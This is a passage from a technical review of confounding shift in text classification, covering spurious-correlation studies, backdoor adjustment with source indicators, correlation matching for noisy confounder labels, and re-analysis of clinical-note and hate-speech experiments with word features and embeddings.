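The second evaluation, *Baszta* (2026), concerns a safety classifier for Polish text. A logistic regression on TF-IDF features of words and character sequences scored 0.868 on validation data and 0.462 on an outside test set. HerBERT, a BERT-style model for Polish, scored 0.911 and 0.496 after fine-tuning. Its lead over the logistic regression shrinks from 0.043 to 0.034 on the outside texts, although the paper credits the transformer with robustness that word features lack. A line through the logistic regression and a weaker naive Bayes model (0.717 and 0.393) predicts 0.482 for HerBERT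 on the outside set. This gives HerBERT an effective robustness of 0.014, which is indistinguishable from zero because only two models define the line.

Other recent work confirms that new domains remain a problem but does not settle which representation works best on them. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), detectors were trained on nine kinds of text and tested on a tenth, and they performed well below the in-domain level in all ten rounds. In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) used a language model to change the style, length or language of the inputs to 16 embedding models. A model that was robust to one kind of change was not necessarily robust to another. Two hospitals' notes can differ in both style and length, so a single robustness score for an encoder could be a poor predictor of its performance on notes from a new hospital.

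### Learning from a few counterexamples

Pretraining can also help when the training data contain a misleading shortcut. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) examines this in natural language inference. In the MNLI training set, which has 393,000 sentence pairs, a second sentence that repeats the words of the first usually follows from it. The HANS test set contains pairs for which this rule fails. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists."

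A BERT network without pretraining scored 67.9% on MNLI and 49.9% on HANS, which is chance level. Pretrained BERT Base scored 84.5% and 62.5%, and RoBERTa Large scored 89.1% and 77.1%. Tu and colleagues suspected that the pretrained models had learned from the few training pairs that break the rule. MNLI has 727 pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. When they removed high-overlap pairs that break the rule, accuracy on HANS fell, eventually to near chance for most of the pretrained models. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect.

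A second task shows how much a few training examples can matter. The models had to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and they could use a shortcut because questions with the same words usually do. "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" has the same words as "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?", so a binary unigram vector can't distinguish them. The training set of 364,000 pairs contains only 247 such counterexamples. On a test set rich in these cases, BERT Base scored 36.1%, lower than the network without pretraining, which scored 40.6%. Training BERT Base on related datasets at the same time raised its score to 45.9%. Removing 228 counterexamples from the training data reduced this to 38.2%, whereas removing 228 random pairs reduced it only to 44.3%.

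In pooled hospital data, the counterexamples are positive notes from the hospital with few positives and negative notes from the hospital with many. One of Ding's training sets has 800 texts, of which 40 are positive texts from the source with the lower rate of positives. That is 5% of the data, compared with 0.2% in MNLI, but far fewer examples. The shortcut is also harder to unlearn, because the hospital still helps predict the label of any note whose wording leaves it in doubt, whereas counting shared words adds nothing once a network fully captures the meaning of two sentences.

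The two sets of studies also differ on whether long training helps. BERT's accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth pass through the data, long after its accuracy on MNLI had levelled off, because it learned the counterexamples more slowly. Ding's RoBERTa made 20 passes on two of the tasks, but in the worst case it still ranked texts worse than chance. With so few texts, a network can memorise the counterexamples without learning what they have in common.

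### Groups within one dataset

A classifier can have high average accuracy and still fail often on counterexamples. Suppose it is right for only 50% of the harmless comments that mention a particular minority, which make up 2% of the data, and for 95% of all other comments. Its overall accuracy is still 94.1%. *WILDS*, a benchmark collection by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), includes a dataset for this problem called CivilComments, in which a classifier has to recognise toxic comments. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) lists 269,038 training comments and 133,782 test comments, with eight demographic groups. The main score is accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst.

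If groups are defined by both source and label, a confounding shift changes only how common each group is. Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by group size, so such a shift cannot push it below the accuracy of the worst group. An out-of-domain score is not a comparable lower bound.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) adapts comments from the same collection to test confounding shift directly. Its software treats race as the confounder and varies the link between race and the label, as Ding and colleagues did with hospitals.

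Yuan and colleagues had already altered some of these comments to mislead a classifier, producing a dataset called AdvCivil. The better a model did on the original comments, the worse it did on AdvCivil, which they attribute to growing reliance on misleading cues. Their results for other models suggest that part of the pattern may simply be a prior shift. The language model T0-3B was right on 10.6% of the original comments and 80.9% of AdvCivil, while LLaMA-7B with a few examples was right on 89.7% and 20.2%. One would expect these figures if T0-3B called nearly everything toxic, LLaMA-7B called almost nothing toxic, and about 10% of the original comments and 80% of AdvCivil were toxic. Any model that learned to call fewer comments toxic would then do better on the original comments and worse on AdvCivil.

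### Why good transfer does not protect against confounding shift

Tan and colleagues distinguish moving to a new source from a change in P(Y|Z), the distribution of labels within each source, when the sources are familiar. In one of their examples, a classifier finds discussions of patients' goals for end-of-life care. Its training notes come from palliative care specialists, who often record such discussions, and from a random sample of emergency admissions. If the specialists start to screen all patients, a smaller share of their notes will record such a discussion. The association between the specialists' style and the label then changes, even though the notes come from the same sources as before.

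Many out-of-domain tests don't let a classifier learn such an association. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, trained their sentiment models on one dataset at a time. If all the training texts come from IMDb, IMDb's overall style can't help predict which reviews are positive, so the dataset is not a confounder.

Testing on a single new source also hides the problem. If the texts all share that source's style, the style changes their log-odds by the same amount, so AUPRC stays the same even if that amount is badly wrong. Like the AUPRC within each source in Ding's tests, this AUPRC doesn't measure errors in how texts from different sources rank against each other.

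A classifier can even apply the correct positive rate to a new hospital and the wrong rate to one it was trained on. In the earlier example, two equal sources have positive rates of 0.5 and 0.1. If a new hospital's style resembles both sources equally, the classifier applies a rate of 0.3, which is correct if the new hospital's rate happens to be 0.3. If the two original hospitals swap rates, the same classifier applies the wrong rate to each.

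RoBERTa had the best out-of-domain scores on film reviews, but a smaller version of it was the least robust classifier in Ding's simulated shifts. Although the tasks and training sets differ too much for a direct comparison, the contrast shows that results on one kind of test can be a poor guide to results on the other.

Pretrained models are better at detecting unfamiliar texts, but this does not help with confounding shift. Hendrycks and colleagues flagged texts that a model classified with low confidence, setting the threshold to catch 95% of texts from other datasets. At that threshold, the bag-of-words model wrongly flagged 88% of ordinary film reviews on average, compared with 33% for BERT Base. A hospital could use such flags to send unfamiliar notes to a person. After a confounding shift, however, the notes still come from hospitals in the classifier's training data, and it may be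 most confident about the notes with the clearest cues to their source.

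## Backdoor adjustment with word features

Leaving the source of the texts out of the model biases the classifier, so in 2016 Landeiro and Culotta proposed a way to include it, called backdoor adjustment. During training, the classifier receives the source of each text as an extra input. When it classifies a new text, it makes one prediction for each possible source and averages the results. Landeiro and Culotta tested the method on binary unigram vectors and similar word features.

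### The algorithm

The training data must record where each text comes from, but the texts to be classified need no such record. For two sources, the steps are:

1. Append two coordinates, the source indicators, to every training vector. They are (v, 0) for a text from source 0 and (0, v) for a text from source 1. The number v is the adjustment strength, and its default is 1.
2. Fit a logistic regression with an L2 penalty to the labels, using the longer vectors.
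3. Calculate P(z), each source's share of the training texts.
4. For a new text, set the indicators as if it came from source 0 and calculate the probability that it is positive. Then do the same for source 1.
5. Average the two probabilities, weighted by the sources' shares:

P_adjusted(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

In the earlier example of two equally large sources with positive rates of 0.5 and 0.1, the model's prediction for a text with task evidence of 4 to 1 is 0.80 with the source set to 0 and 0.31 with the source set to 1. Backdoor adjustment averages these to 0.55, whichever source the text comes from. If the positive rates swap, this prediction is off by 0.25, compared with 0.49 for a classifier that recognises the source. If the rates stay the same, the adjusted prediction is also off by 0.25, while the classifier that recognises the source is exactly right.

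The adjustment also gives the classifier the same evidence threshold in both sources. It labels a text positive if the evidence exceeds 3 to 1, whereas an unadjusted classifier that identifies the source uses thresholds of 1 to 1 in source 0 and 9 to 1 in source 1.

Backdoor adjustment averages over sources even though a hospital knows where its own notes come from, because entering the true source would restore the predictions of 0.80 and 0.31, along with their dependence on the old positive rates.

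Averaging does not change how the classifier ranks texts. Both predictions rise with the text's own contribution to the log-odds, so their average does too, whatever the values of P(z). Any gain in AUPRC must therefore come from the text weights that the model learns in step 2. Averaging affects scores that depend on a threshold, such as accuracy and F1.

The formula comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference, where it gives the effect of intervening to set x to some value. In a diagram with arrows from the source to both the text and the label, the path from text to label through the source is called a back door, and the formula blocks it. Landeiro and Culotta use the formula only to make predictions that stay accurate when P(Y|Z) changes. They don't claim a causal interpretation for text, since it would be odd to say that using a word causes a person to have a label.

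The formula changes the weight given to each source. An ordinary classifier in effect uses P(z|x), the probability of each source given the text, whereas backdoor adjustment uses P(z). This is why the adjusted prediction of 0.55 is lower than the 0.63 from a classifier given no source cues. Words about drug abuse are themselves more common in source 0, so they make it more likely that the text came from there, which P(z) does not reflect.

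### How two coordinates can matter among thousands

The example assumes that the text weights contain no source information once the model has the indicators. With thousands of words in the vocabulary, it is not obvious that two extra coordinates could keep that information out. Landeiro and Culotta attribute this effect to weight undertraining, a side effect of training. In *Feature Bagging*, Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum describe how a few highly indicative features can swamp many weaker ones, whose weights then stay too small. For example, an early self-driving system learned to steer by a ditch beside the road and drove poorly where there was no ditch.

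Undertraining is normally a fault, because the strong feature may be missing when the model is in use. Backdoor adjustment makes deliberate use of it. The source indicator serves as the strong feature, which mainly reduces the weight of words that reveal the source.

The adjustment strength, v, controls how much weight the word features lose. The L2 penalty constrains features with large values less, so raising v has the same effect as relaxing the penalty on the confounder indicators alone. Raising v has no effect if the software first rescales every feature to the same variance, which Landeiro and Culotta do not do.

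A simple model shows how the weight divides. Suppose each source has m marker words, all of which occur in every one of its texts and never in the other source. To fit the training labels, the source has to contribute an amount b to the log-odds. If each marker word has weight w and the indicator has weight u, then

m w + v u = b

The penalty on these weights is proportional to m w² + u². Shifting a small part of the contribution from the words to the indicator saves penalty as long as w is greater than u / v, so the penalty is smallest when u = v w. The words then contribute m w and the indicator contributes v² w. The m ones that stand for the marker words form a vector of length s = √m, which gives

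share left in the text = s² / (s² + v²)

The table applies this to texts with 25 marker words. The last column gives the factor by which the remaining text weights multiply the odds of a positive label in source 0 relative to source 1, given the same task evidence. Without adjustment, this factor is 9, the ratio of the odds at a positive rate of 0.5 to the odds at a rate of 0.1.

| Adjustment strength v | Share left in the text | Remaining factor in the odds |
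|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 8.3 |
| 5 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.0 |

This is an illustration, not a result about real classifiers. It assumes that the words and the indicator identify the source equally well, so that only the penalty determines how the weight is split between them. In real data, marker words are missing from some texts and appear in others from the wrong source, while the indicator is always right. Fitting the training labels therefore also favours the indicator, and the words should keep less of the source's effect than the formula implies.

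Landeiro and Culotta examined the fitted weights for the Twitter users in New York and Los Angeles, using the training set where most of the New Yorkers were men. They compared the ten words most typical of a city with the ten most typical of a gender. As expected, adjustment moved the weights of gender words such as "bestie" and "makeup" very close to zero, and closer with v = 10 than with v = 1. The weights of the city words also shrank a little, but those words stayed important.

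Adjustment also corrected the signs of some weights. At v = 10, the share of words whose weights indicated the wrong city stayed roughly constant regardless of how strongly gender and city were linked.

### Simulated shifts on Twitter and in film reviews

For the Twitter task, Landeiro and Culotta used 6,000 users, divided equally among the four combinations of gender and city. They represented each user by a binary unigram vector built from up to 3,200 of the user's tweets. To simulate shifts, they varied the share of New Yorkers among the men from 10% to 90%, independently in the training and test data.

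They compared backdoor adjustment with three other ways to use the recorded source. Subsampling discards training texts until all four combinations of label and source are equally common. Matching puts each text in a pair with one that has the same source and the opposite label, and trains the classifier to tell the two apart. The "sum out" method predicts label and source together as one of four classes, then adds up the probabilities of the classes that share each label. The table covers shifts of at least 0.6 in the correlation between gender and city.

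| Method | Accuracy compared with backdoor adjustment at v = 10 |
|---|---|
| Subsampling | about equal |
| Backdoor adjustment at v = 1 | about 15 points lower |
| Ordinary logistic regression | about 20 points lower |
| Matching | about 20 points lower |
| Sum out | up to 30 points lower |

At v = 1, backdoor adjustment scores only about 5 points higher than ordinary logistic regression. This fits the share formula, since a user's collected tweets should contain many words associated with gender.

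Setting v = 10 lowered accuracy by about 2 points when training and test data had the same link between gender and city. If adjustment gained 20 points under an extreme shift and lost 2 under no shift, and no other shifts were possible, it would raise average accuracy once the chance of the extreme shift exceeded 9%. Smaller shifts bring smaller gains, so the threshold in practice depends on the range of shifts a developer expects.

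Matching was, surprisingly, no more robust than ordinary logistic regression, even though both texts in a matched pair have the same source, so source cues shouldn't help to tell them apart. Landeiro and Culotta suspect that the training set was too small for the sum-out method to learn label and gender jointly.

The second task was to tell positive from negative film reviews on IMDb, with the horror genre as the confounder. Backdoor adjustment was again the most robust method, but accuracy varied less than on Twitter. Only about 18% of the films are horror, which limits how much genre can reduce accuracy.

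Subsampling had been among the best methods on Twitter, but it scored about ten points below the others on IMDb. The number of IMDb reviews varies widely across combinations of genre and sentiment, and subsampling cuts every combination to the size of the smallest. The same problem occurs in the earlier training set of 800 texts, where only 40 are positive texts from the source with the lower positive rate. Subsampling keeps 40 texts of each kind, or 160 in total, while backdoor adjustment uses all 800.

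Landeiro and Culotta compared adjustment at v = 10 with ordinary logistic regression at 32 sizes of shift across both tasks. Adjustment was significantly better at 19 of them and significantly worse at 8, and the other 5 showed no significant difference. This tally counts every size of shift once, however rare it might be in practice, so it doesn't show how often adjustment would help a real project.

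It is still unclear whether backdoor adjustment or subsampling works better for newer classifiers. In their 2026 tests of neural networks, Tan and colleagues found that simple resampling beat more complicated methods. Their toolkit includes backdoor adjustment, which they recommend for classifiers that prove sensitive to shifts, but their main results table does not include it.

### A change of government and three years of tweets

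Two further experiments used naturally occurring shifts. The first used the speeches from before and after Canada's change of government. Landeiro and Culotta trained on the 36th Parliament, added speakers from the 39th one at a time, and tested on other speakers from the 39th.

Party and government status coincide completely in the 36th Parliament, so the indicator can reduce the weight on policy words as easily as the weight on words that reflect the habits of government speakers. Adjustment can only begin to work once the training set includes Liberals in opposition and Conservatives in government.

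With five speakers from the new Parliament, subsampling beat the other methods by 5 to 15 points. Subsampling needs equal numbers of all four combinations, so it can have used at most eight speakers at that stage. Adjustment at v = 10 overtook it after 58 new speakers and finished about one point ahead. Ordinary logistic regression and matching recovered most slowly. Landeiro and Culotta conclude that after a sudden and extreme change it may be best to discard most of the old data at first, and use adjustment once a modest number of new examples is available.

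The other experiment followed a gradual change. Classifiers predicted the party of 520 members of the US Congress from their 977,000 tweets, and the confounder was whether the topic was healthcare. The classifiers trained on four-week periods from late 2013 and predicted for four-week periods between January 2014 and August 2016. No member appeared in both the training and test data of the same trial.

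The difference in correlation between training and test data ranged from −0.1 to 0.4, compared with up to 1.6 in either direction in the simulated Twitter shifts. Even this milder shift reduced the F1 score of ordinary logistic regression from 0.785 without a shift to 0.64 at a difference of 0.4. Adjustment at v = 10 scored about the same as logistic regression when there was no shift and about 8 points higher at 0.4.

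Adjustment thus prevented roughly half of the loss. Some of the remaining loss may be unrelated to healthcare, because the topics and vocabulary of political tweets also change over three years. Landeiro and Culotta balanced the parties in each sample but could not hold everything else constant the way they had in the simulations.

### Clinical notes

In their first study, Ding and colleagues tested the method on the drug abuse corpus, the setting closest to pooled hospital data. With binary unigram vectors and v = 10, the adjusted classifiers had an AUPRC between 0.90 and 0.94 across the shifts and three mixtures of the two hospitals, compared with 0.87 to 0.95 without adjustment.

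Whether adjustment helped depended on the direction of the shift. MIMIC-III had the lower positive rate in training. When it supplied a much larger share of the positive notes in the test set than in training, adjustment raised AUPRC by 0.02 to 0.04. When the University of Washington supplied an even larger share than in training, adjustment lowered AUPRC by 0.01 to 0.02, probably because source cues are more useful then.

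These gains are not comparable with the 20-point gain on Twitter, which is far larger but measures accuracy rather than AUPRC. The unadjusted classifier also left less room for improvement on the clinical notes, where its AUPRC never fell below 0.87.

### Choosing the adjustment strength

A higher v removes more source information, but it can reduce the weight of words that help predict the label. Landeiro and Culotta varied v on the Twitter data under large shifts. Accuracy was low and flat for v below 0.1, then rose by 15 points and levelled off once v reached about 10.

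They also proposed a way to choose v from the training data alone. It simulates shifts within the training set, in the same way as the tests of robustness:

1. Draw many pairs of smaller datasets from the training data, one for fitting and one for validation, with different links between label and source.
2. Fit a model on the first dataset of each pair for every candidate v, by default 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.
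3. Calculate each model's F1 on the other dataset of its pair.
4. Choose the v that maximises mean(F1) − sd(F1) / t.

Here sd is the standard deviation of F1 across the pairs, and t sets the trade-off between average performance and stability. Suppose v = 5 gives a mean of 0.840 with a standard deviation of 0.040, while v = 10 gives 0.835 and 0.030. With the default of t = 1, the totals are 0.800 and 0.805, so the rule selects 10. With t = 5, they are 0.832 and 0.829, so it selects 5. On the Twitter data, the rule similarly selected 10 by default and 5 when t was large, and eventually 50 as t decreased.

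The rule needs enough texts of all four combinations to build the validation sets. It would not work on the 36th Canadian Parliament, for example, where two of the combinations don't occur. It also weights every simulated shift equally, so a developer who expects only mild shifts may get a higher v than necessary.

The exact value of v mattered less on the clinical notes. Ding and colleagues found similar results with 1, 10 and 100, although those with 1 and 100 varied more across repeated runs. The notes are short, so each should contain fewer source words than thousands of tweets do. By the share formula, a small v is then enough to move much of the weight.

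### Wrong or missing source labels

Hospitals can usually record the origin of a note exactly, but traits such as an author's gender, age or ethnicity often have to be guessed. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, tested how much errors in these guesses matter by changing some of the gender labels in the Twitter data. With the original labels, adjustment raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.85 when the link between gender and city was much weaker in the test data than in the training data. The standard deviation of F1 across different shifts was 0.028 with the original labels and 0.062 when 20% of the labels were wrong. Their 2018 article reports a similar experiment with a smaller gain, from 0.78 to 0.82. Even the original labels contain errors, because they come from users' first names.

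Errors in the group indicator weaken the adjustment in two ways. They make the link between the indicator and the label look weaker than it is (attenuation bias), so the classifier gives the indicator too little weight. They also make the two groups' vocabularies look more alike, so the classifier shifts less weight to the indicator from the words that reveal the group.

The 2017 method is for training data without any gender labels. It starts with a separate set of users whose gender is known and trains a classifier to predict gender from tweets. This classifier then labels the main training set, and the remaining steps, called correlation matching, correct its labels:

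1. Estimate the variance of the gender classifier's errors, V_e, by cross-validation on the separate set.
2. Calculate the correlation r′ between the city and the predicted gender in the main set.
3. Estimate the true correlation as r = r′ × √(1 + V_e / V_z), where V_z is the variance of the predicted gender minus V_e.
4. Go through the predicted labels and change a label whenever this brings the correlation closer to the estimate. Stop when the gap no longer shrinks.
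5. Run backdoor adjustment with the corrected labels.

For example, suppose both genders are equally common, the classifier mislabels 20% of each, and the observed correlation is 0.30. The variance of the predictions is 0.25 and V_e is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so V_z is 0.09. The correction factor is √(1 + 0.16 / 0.09) = 1.67, and the estimated correlation is 0.50. In this balanced case, the factor equals 1 / (1 − 2e) for an error rate of e. This is exactly right if the errors are unrelated to the city, which may not be true when gender is guessed from tweets.

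Landeiro and Culotta's description of step 4 is inconsistent. They sort the labels from highest to lowest confidence, but say this order changes the labels most likely to be wrong first. Starting with the lowest-confidence labels would do that.

The correction worked well on the Twitter data. The estimated correlation differed from the true one by at most 0.1, compared with up to 0.4 before the correction. When the true correlation was 0.8, the F1 of the gender labels rose from 0.77 to 0.90. Under the most extreme shifts, the city classifier's F1 improved by 10 to 15 points, almost as much as with the recorded genders.

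A simpler alternative is to discard every user whose gender the classifier can't predict confidently. This also improved the labels, but requiring 90% confidence removed about half of the training set. The table shows the standard deviation of the city classifier's F1 across shifts, so lower is more robust. Its results for the discarding method use a 75% confidence threshold.

| F1 of the gender classifier | Labels not corrected | Correlation matching | Uncertain users discarded |
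|---|---|---|---|
| 0.784 | 0.064 | 0.021 | 0.061 |
| 0.702 | 0.068 | 0.036 | 0.080 |
| 0.645 | 0.071 | 0.054 | 0.101 |
| 0.557 | 0.072 | 0.124 | 0.095 |

Landeiro and Culotta recommend correlation matching only if the gender classifier's F1 is above about 0.65. When the F1 was 0.557, the corrected labels made the city classifier less robust than the uncorrected labels did.

Results were weaker on a second task, predicting whether 4,084 Twitter users smoke, again with gender as the confounder. The best F1 was about 0.75, compared with 0.9 for the city task. Correlation matching did best when the link between gender and smoking was much stronger in training than in testing, but its performance dropped for large shifts in the opposite direction. Without any shift, the adjusted classifiers were about 5 points worse than the best method, even when they had the recorded genders. The smoking labels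 were less reliable than the city labels because many of them came from another classifier.

### Several confounders and over-adjustment

Backdoor adjustment extends to several confounders by adding indicators for each one and averaging over all their combinations. The number of combinations grows from 4 for two yes-or-no confounders to 1,024 for ten, and many may never occur in the training data. Landeiro and Culotta suggest estimating P(z), the probability of each combination, by counting each combination directly, treating the confounders as independent and multiplying their separate shares, or modeling only the links between pairs. Counting needs the most data but requires the fewest assumptions, and they used it for their tests with two confounders.

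Those tests used Yelp reviews of businesses in Scotland and Wisconsin, with review sentiment as the label and v = 1. In one experiment, the confounders were the business's location and type. Adjustment raised F1 by up to 15% over ordinary logistic regression and never lowered it by more than 2%.

The other experiment replaced location with the reviewer's gender. Adjusting for the type of business still helped, but when the link between gender and sentiment changed, the adjusted classifier did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Controlling for a variable that has little influence on the text can reduce performance, which is called over-adjustment. Here, men and women wrote such similar reviews that there was almost no gender bias to remove.

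The indicators can still do harm in that case. If women wrote 90% of the positive reviews in a training set, an indicator for gender predicts the label well, so the classifier gives less weight to words like "delicious" and "awful". When the classifier then averages over both genders, the indicator no longer helps to distinguish one review from another. Landeiro and Culotta describe this as overfitting to a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has no real predictive value.

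They suggest two remedies. The first is to use knowledge of the subject to adjust only for variables that clearly affect the wording. The second is to train a classifier to predict each confounder from the text and choose a smaller v for those it predicts poorly. In the Yelp reviews, such a classifier's poor results for gender would have been a warning. They left the second idea for future work, so there is no tested rule for choosing v from a classifier's score.

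## Whether dense embeddings are harder to adjust

Backdoor adjustment only adds a source indicator to the vector representing a text, so it can be used with both embeddings and word-presence vectors (binary unigrams). In their first study, Ding and colleagues found Sentence-BERT embeddings of clinical notes "less conducive to backdoor adjustment" than binary unigrams. Slopes from the Llama 2 study and Ding's thesis seem to confirm this, but the AUPRC scores do not. Training in both directions also shows that the slopes left after adjusting Sentence-BERT depend little on the sources' positive rates in training.

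### Slopes after adjustment

The Llama 2 study has the clearest evidence that embeddings are harder to adjust. Ding and colleagues adjusted all five representations with the same strength, v = 10, at a training alpha of 0.33. The table gives the robustness slopes after adjustment, with the overall positive rate in the column headings.

| Representation | Drug abuse, 0.20 | Drug abuse, 0.48 | Drug abuse, 0.72 | Hate speech, 0.36 | Hate speech, 0.44 | Hate speech, 0.52 |
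|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary unigrams | 0.009 | −0.001 | 0.002 | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.008 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.005 | −0.012 | −0.007 | −0.011 | −0.013 | −0.009 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.017 | −0.017 | −0.014 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.002 | −0.016 | −0.015 | −0.009 |
| Llama 2-70B | −0.002 | −0.003 | 0.003 | −0.021 | −0.021 | −0.013 |

On hate speech, all five representations had nearly the same slope before adjustment. At a positive rate of 0.36, adjustment changed the slope from −0.044 to −0.001 for binary unigrams, from −0.039 to −0.011 for Sentence-BERT and from −0.040 to −0.021 for Llama 2-70B. On average over the three positive rates, adjustment removed 90% of the slope for binary unigrams, 67% for Sentence-BERT and between 46% and 58% for the Llama 2 models.

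The clinical notes show no such pattern. Adjustment removed 79% of the average absolute slope for binary unigrams, 78% for Sentence-BERT and between 73% and 86% for Llama 2. The largest reduction was for Llama 2-70B, which had the smallest on hate speech. Sentence-BERT still has the steepest slope in two of the three columns after adjustment, but its slope was about twice as steep as that of binary unigrams before adjustment. At every positive rate, adjustment changed the slope more for Sentence-BERT than for binary unigrams.

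Ding's thesis seems to show a much larger gap between the two representations. Across three tasks and two training directions, adjustment reduced the mean absolute slope by 71% for binary unigrams (from 0.112 to 0.032) but by only 26% for Sentence-BERT (from 0.108 to 0.080). By this measure, adjusted binary unigrams were the most robust method in the thesis.

### Scores after adjustment

In the first study, adjustment raised AUPRC by 0.04 to 0.06 with Sentence-BERT and by 0.02 to 0.04 with binary unigrams at the highest test alphas, so a steeper slope does not mean that adjustment helps less. At low test alphas, adjustment lowered AUPRC by 0.01 to 0.02 with either representation. The adjusted embeddings still did slightly worse overall than the adjusted binary unigrams, with an AUPRC of 0.87 to 0.93 compared with 0.90 to 0.94 when each hospital supplied half of the notes.

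In the thesis, the embeddings have the higher average scores after adjustment.

| Representation | Best case, unadjusted | Best case, adjusted | Worst case, unadjusted | Worst case, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary unigrams | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The trade-off is almost the same for both representations. If only the best and worst cases could occur, adjustment would raise the expected AUPRC with either representation once the probability of the worst case exceeded about 43%. On Landeiro and Culotta's Twitter data, the corresponding threshold for accuracy was only 9%.

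In the Llama 2 study, Ding and colleagues also report that adjusted binary unigrams typically had a lower AUPRC than the embeddings, especially on hate speech. They write that these scores "deteriorate rapidly", probably meaning that the adjustment itself lowered the AUPRC of binary unigrams. They can't mean that the scores fell as test alpha changed, because the slope is close to zero.

Ding's thesis contains two conflicting sets of results for adjusted binary unigrams on hate speech. The summary tables list worst-case scores of 0.63 and 0.67 for the two training directions, up from 0.54 and 0.58 without adjustment. In the chapter on editing network weights, adjustment lowered the scores from 0.51 and 0.54 to 0.44 and 0.46. Half of the test texts in that chapter are positive, so a random ranking would score about 0.5. If the lower figures are right, the adjusted word classifier does no better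 than chance in the worst case on hate speech, the task with the best evidence that word features are easier to adjust.

### Training in both directions

In the thesis, adjusted Sentence-BERT has nearly the same negative slope whether the training alpha is 0.2 or 5: −0.149 and −0.173 on cognitive distortion, −0.049 and −0.044 on hate speech, and −0.028 and −0.035 on drug abuse. If these remaining slopes came from reliance on the old positive rates, they would have opposite signs at the two alphas.

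As with the unadjusted classifiers, the two slopes split into reliance on the old rates and a constant tilt:

reliance = (slope at training alpha 5 − slope at training alpha 0.2) / 2

tilt = (slope at training alpha 5 + slope at training alpha 0.2) / 2

Ding does not make this calculation. The table applies it to the published slopes.

| Representation and task | Reliance, unadjusted | Reliance, adjusted | Tilt, unadjusted | Tilt, adjusted |
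|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, drug abuse | 0.074 | −0.004 | −0.010 | −0.032 |
| Sentence-BERT, hate speech | 0.103 | 0.003 | −0.036 | −0.047 |
| Sentence-BERT, distortion | 0.148 | −0.012 | −0.069 | −0.161 |
| Binary unigrams, drug abuse | 0.048 | 0.004 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| Binary unigrams, hate speech | 0.152 | 0.035 | −0.002 | 0.011 |
| Binary unigrams, distortion | 0.136 | 0.000 | −0.023 | −0.058 |

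By this estimate, adjustment removed almost all of Sentence-BERT's reliance on the training rates. The average size of the reliance fell from 0.108 to 0.006 for Sentence-BERT, and from 0.112 to 0.013 for binary unigrams. The largest remaining value was 0.035, for binary unigrams on hate speech.

The 26% figure is therefore misleading, because it compares the reliance before adjustment with the tilt afterwards. The mean absolute slope measures reliance only when the two slopes have opposite signs, as Sentence-BERT's do before adjustment. After adjustment they have the same sign, so the reliance cancels out and the mean measures the tilt instead.

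The AUPRC scores allow a more direct check. The best case for a classifier trained at an alpha of 0.2 and the worst case for one trained at 5 are both tested at 0.2. Any difference in difficulty between the sources affects both scores, so a gap between the scores should come from the alpha used in training. In each cell below, the first score is for training at the same alpha as the test, and the second is for training at its reciprocal.

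| Task and test alpha | Sentence-BERT, unadjusted | Sentence-BERT, adjusted | Binary unigrams, unadjusted | Binary unigrams, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse, 0.2 | 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Drug abuse, 5 | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.95 / 0.94 |
| Hate speech, 0.2 | 0.83 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.81 | 0.75 / 0.58 | 0.65 / 0.67 |
| Hate speech, 5 | 0.82 / 0.63 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.80 / 0.54 | 0.74 / 0.63 |
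| Distortion, 0.2 | 0.89 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.81 / 0.63 | 0.75 / 0.76 |
| Distortion, 5 | 0.83 / 0.59 | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.79 / 0.59 | 0.68 / 0.68 |

Without adjustment, training in the same direction as the test raises the score by an average of 0.16 with either representation. With adjustment, the average advantage is −0.01 for Sentence-BERT and 0.02 for binary unigrams. Most of the adjusted scores have standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.05, so neither average is clearly different from zero.

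On cognitive distortions, adjusted Sentence-BERT trained at an alpha of 5 has a worst-case AUPRC of 0.87, the highest of any method in that setting, but a best-case AUPRC of only 0.63. The "worst" case here has a test alpha of 0.2, where most of the positive texts are diary sentences. The adjusted embeddings do well on such a test set in either training direction, but they score only 0.63 or 0.67 when most of the positives are text messages.

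The estimates of reliance are rough, and the thesis gives no margins of error for the slopes. If each AUPRC score has a standard deviation of 0.02, a reliance calculated from only the two extreme test alphas has a standard deviation of about 0.014, so the values left for Sentence-BERT could all be due to chance. The split also assumes that reliance and tilt add together and that adjustment affects only reliance. The second assumption is evidently wrong, because Sentence-BERT's tilt became steeper on all three tasks.

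The tables in the Llama 2 study give slopes only for a training alpha of 0.33, so the same test is not possible there. The slopes that remain after adjustment on hate speech could therefore reflect reliance, tilt or both. In the thesis, the remaining slope for Sentence-BERT on this task was almost entirely tilt, but the thesis has no adjusted results for frozen Llama 2 embeddings.

### Why adjustment can make the tilt steeper

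A difference in difficulty between the sources doesn't explain the whole tilt. Sentence-BERT's slopes on cognitive distortion averaged −0.10 after Ding equalised the positive rates and −0.16 after backdoor adjustment, although the texts were equally hard in both experiments.

This may be because the source indicator accounts for more than the difference in positive rates. In a hypothetical example, 30% of diary entries and 30% of text messages express a distorted thought, so there is no confounding. Words expressing distress are still more common in the diaries than in the text messages, regardless of the label.

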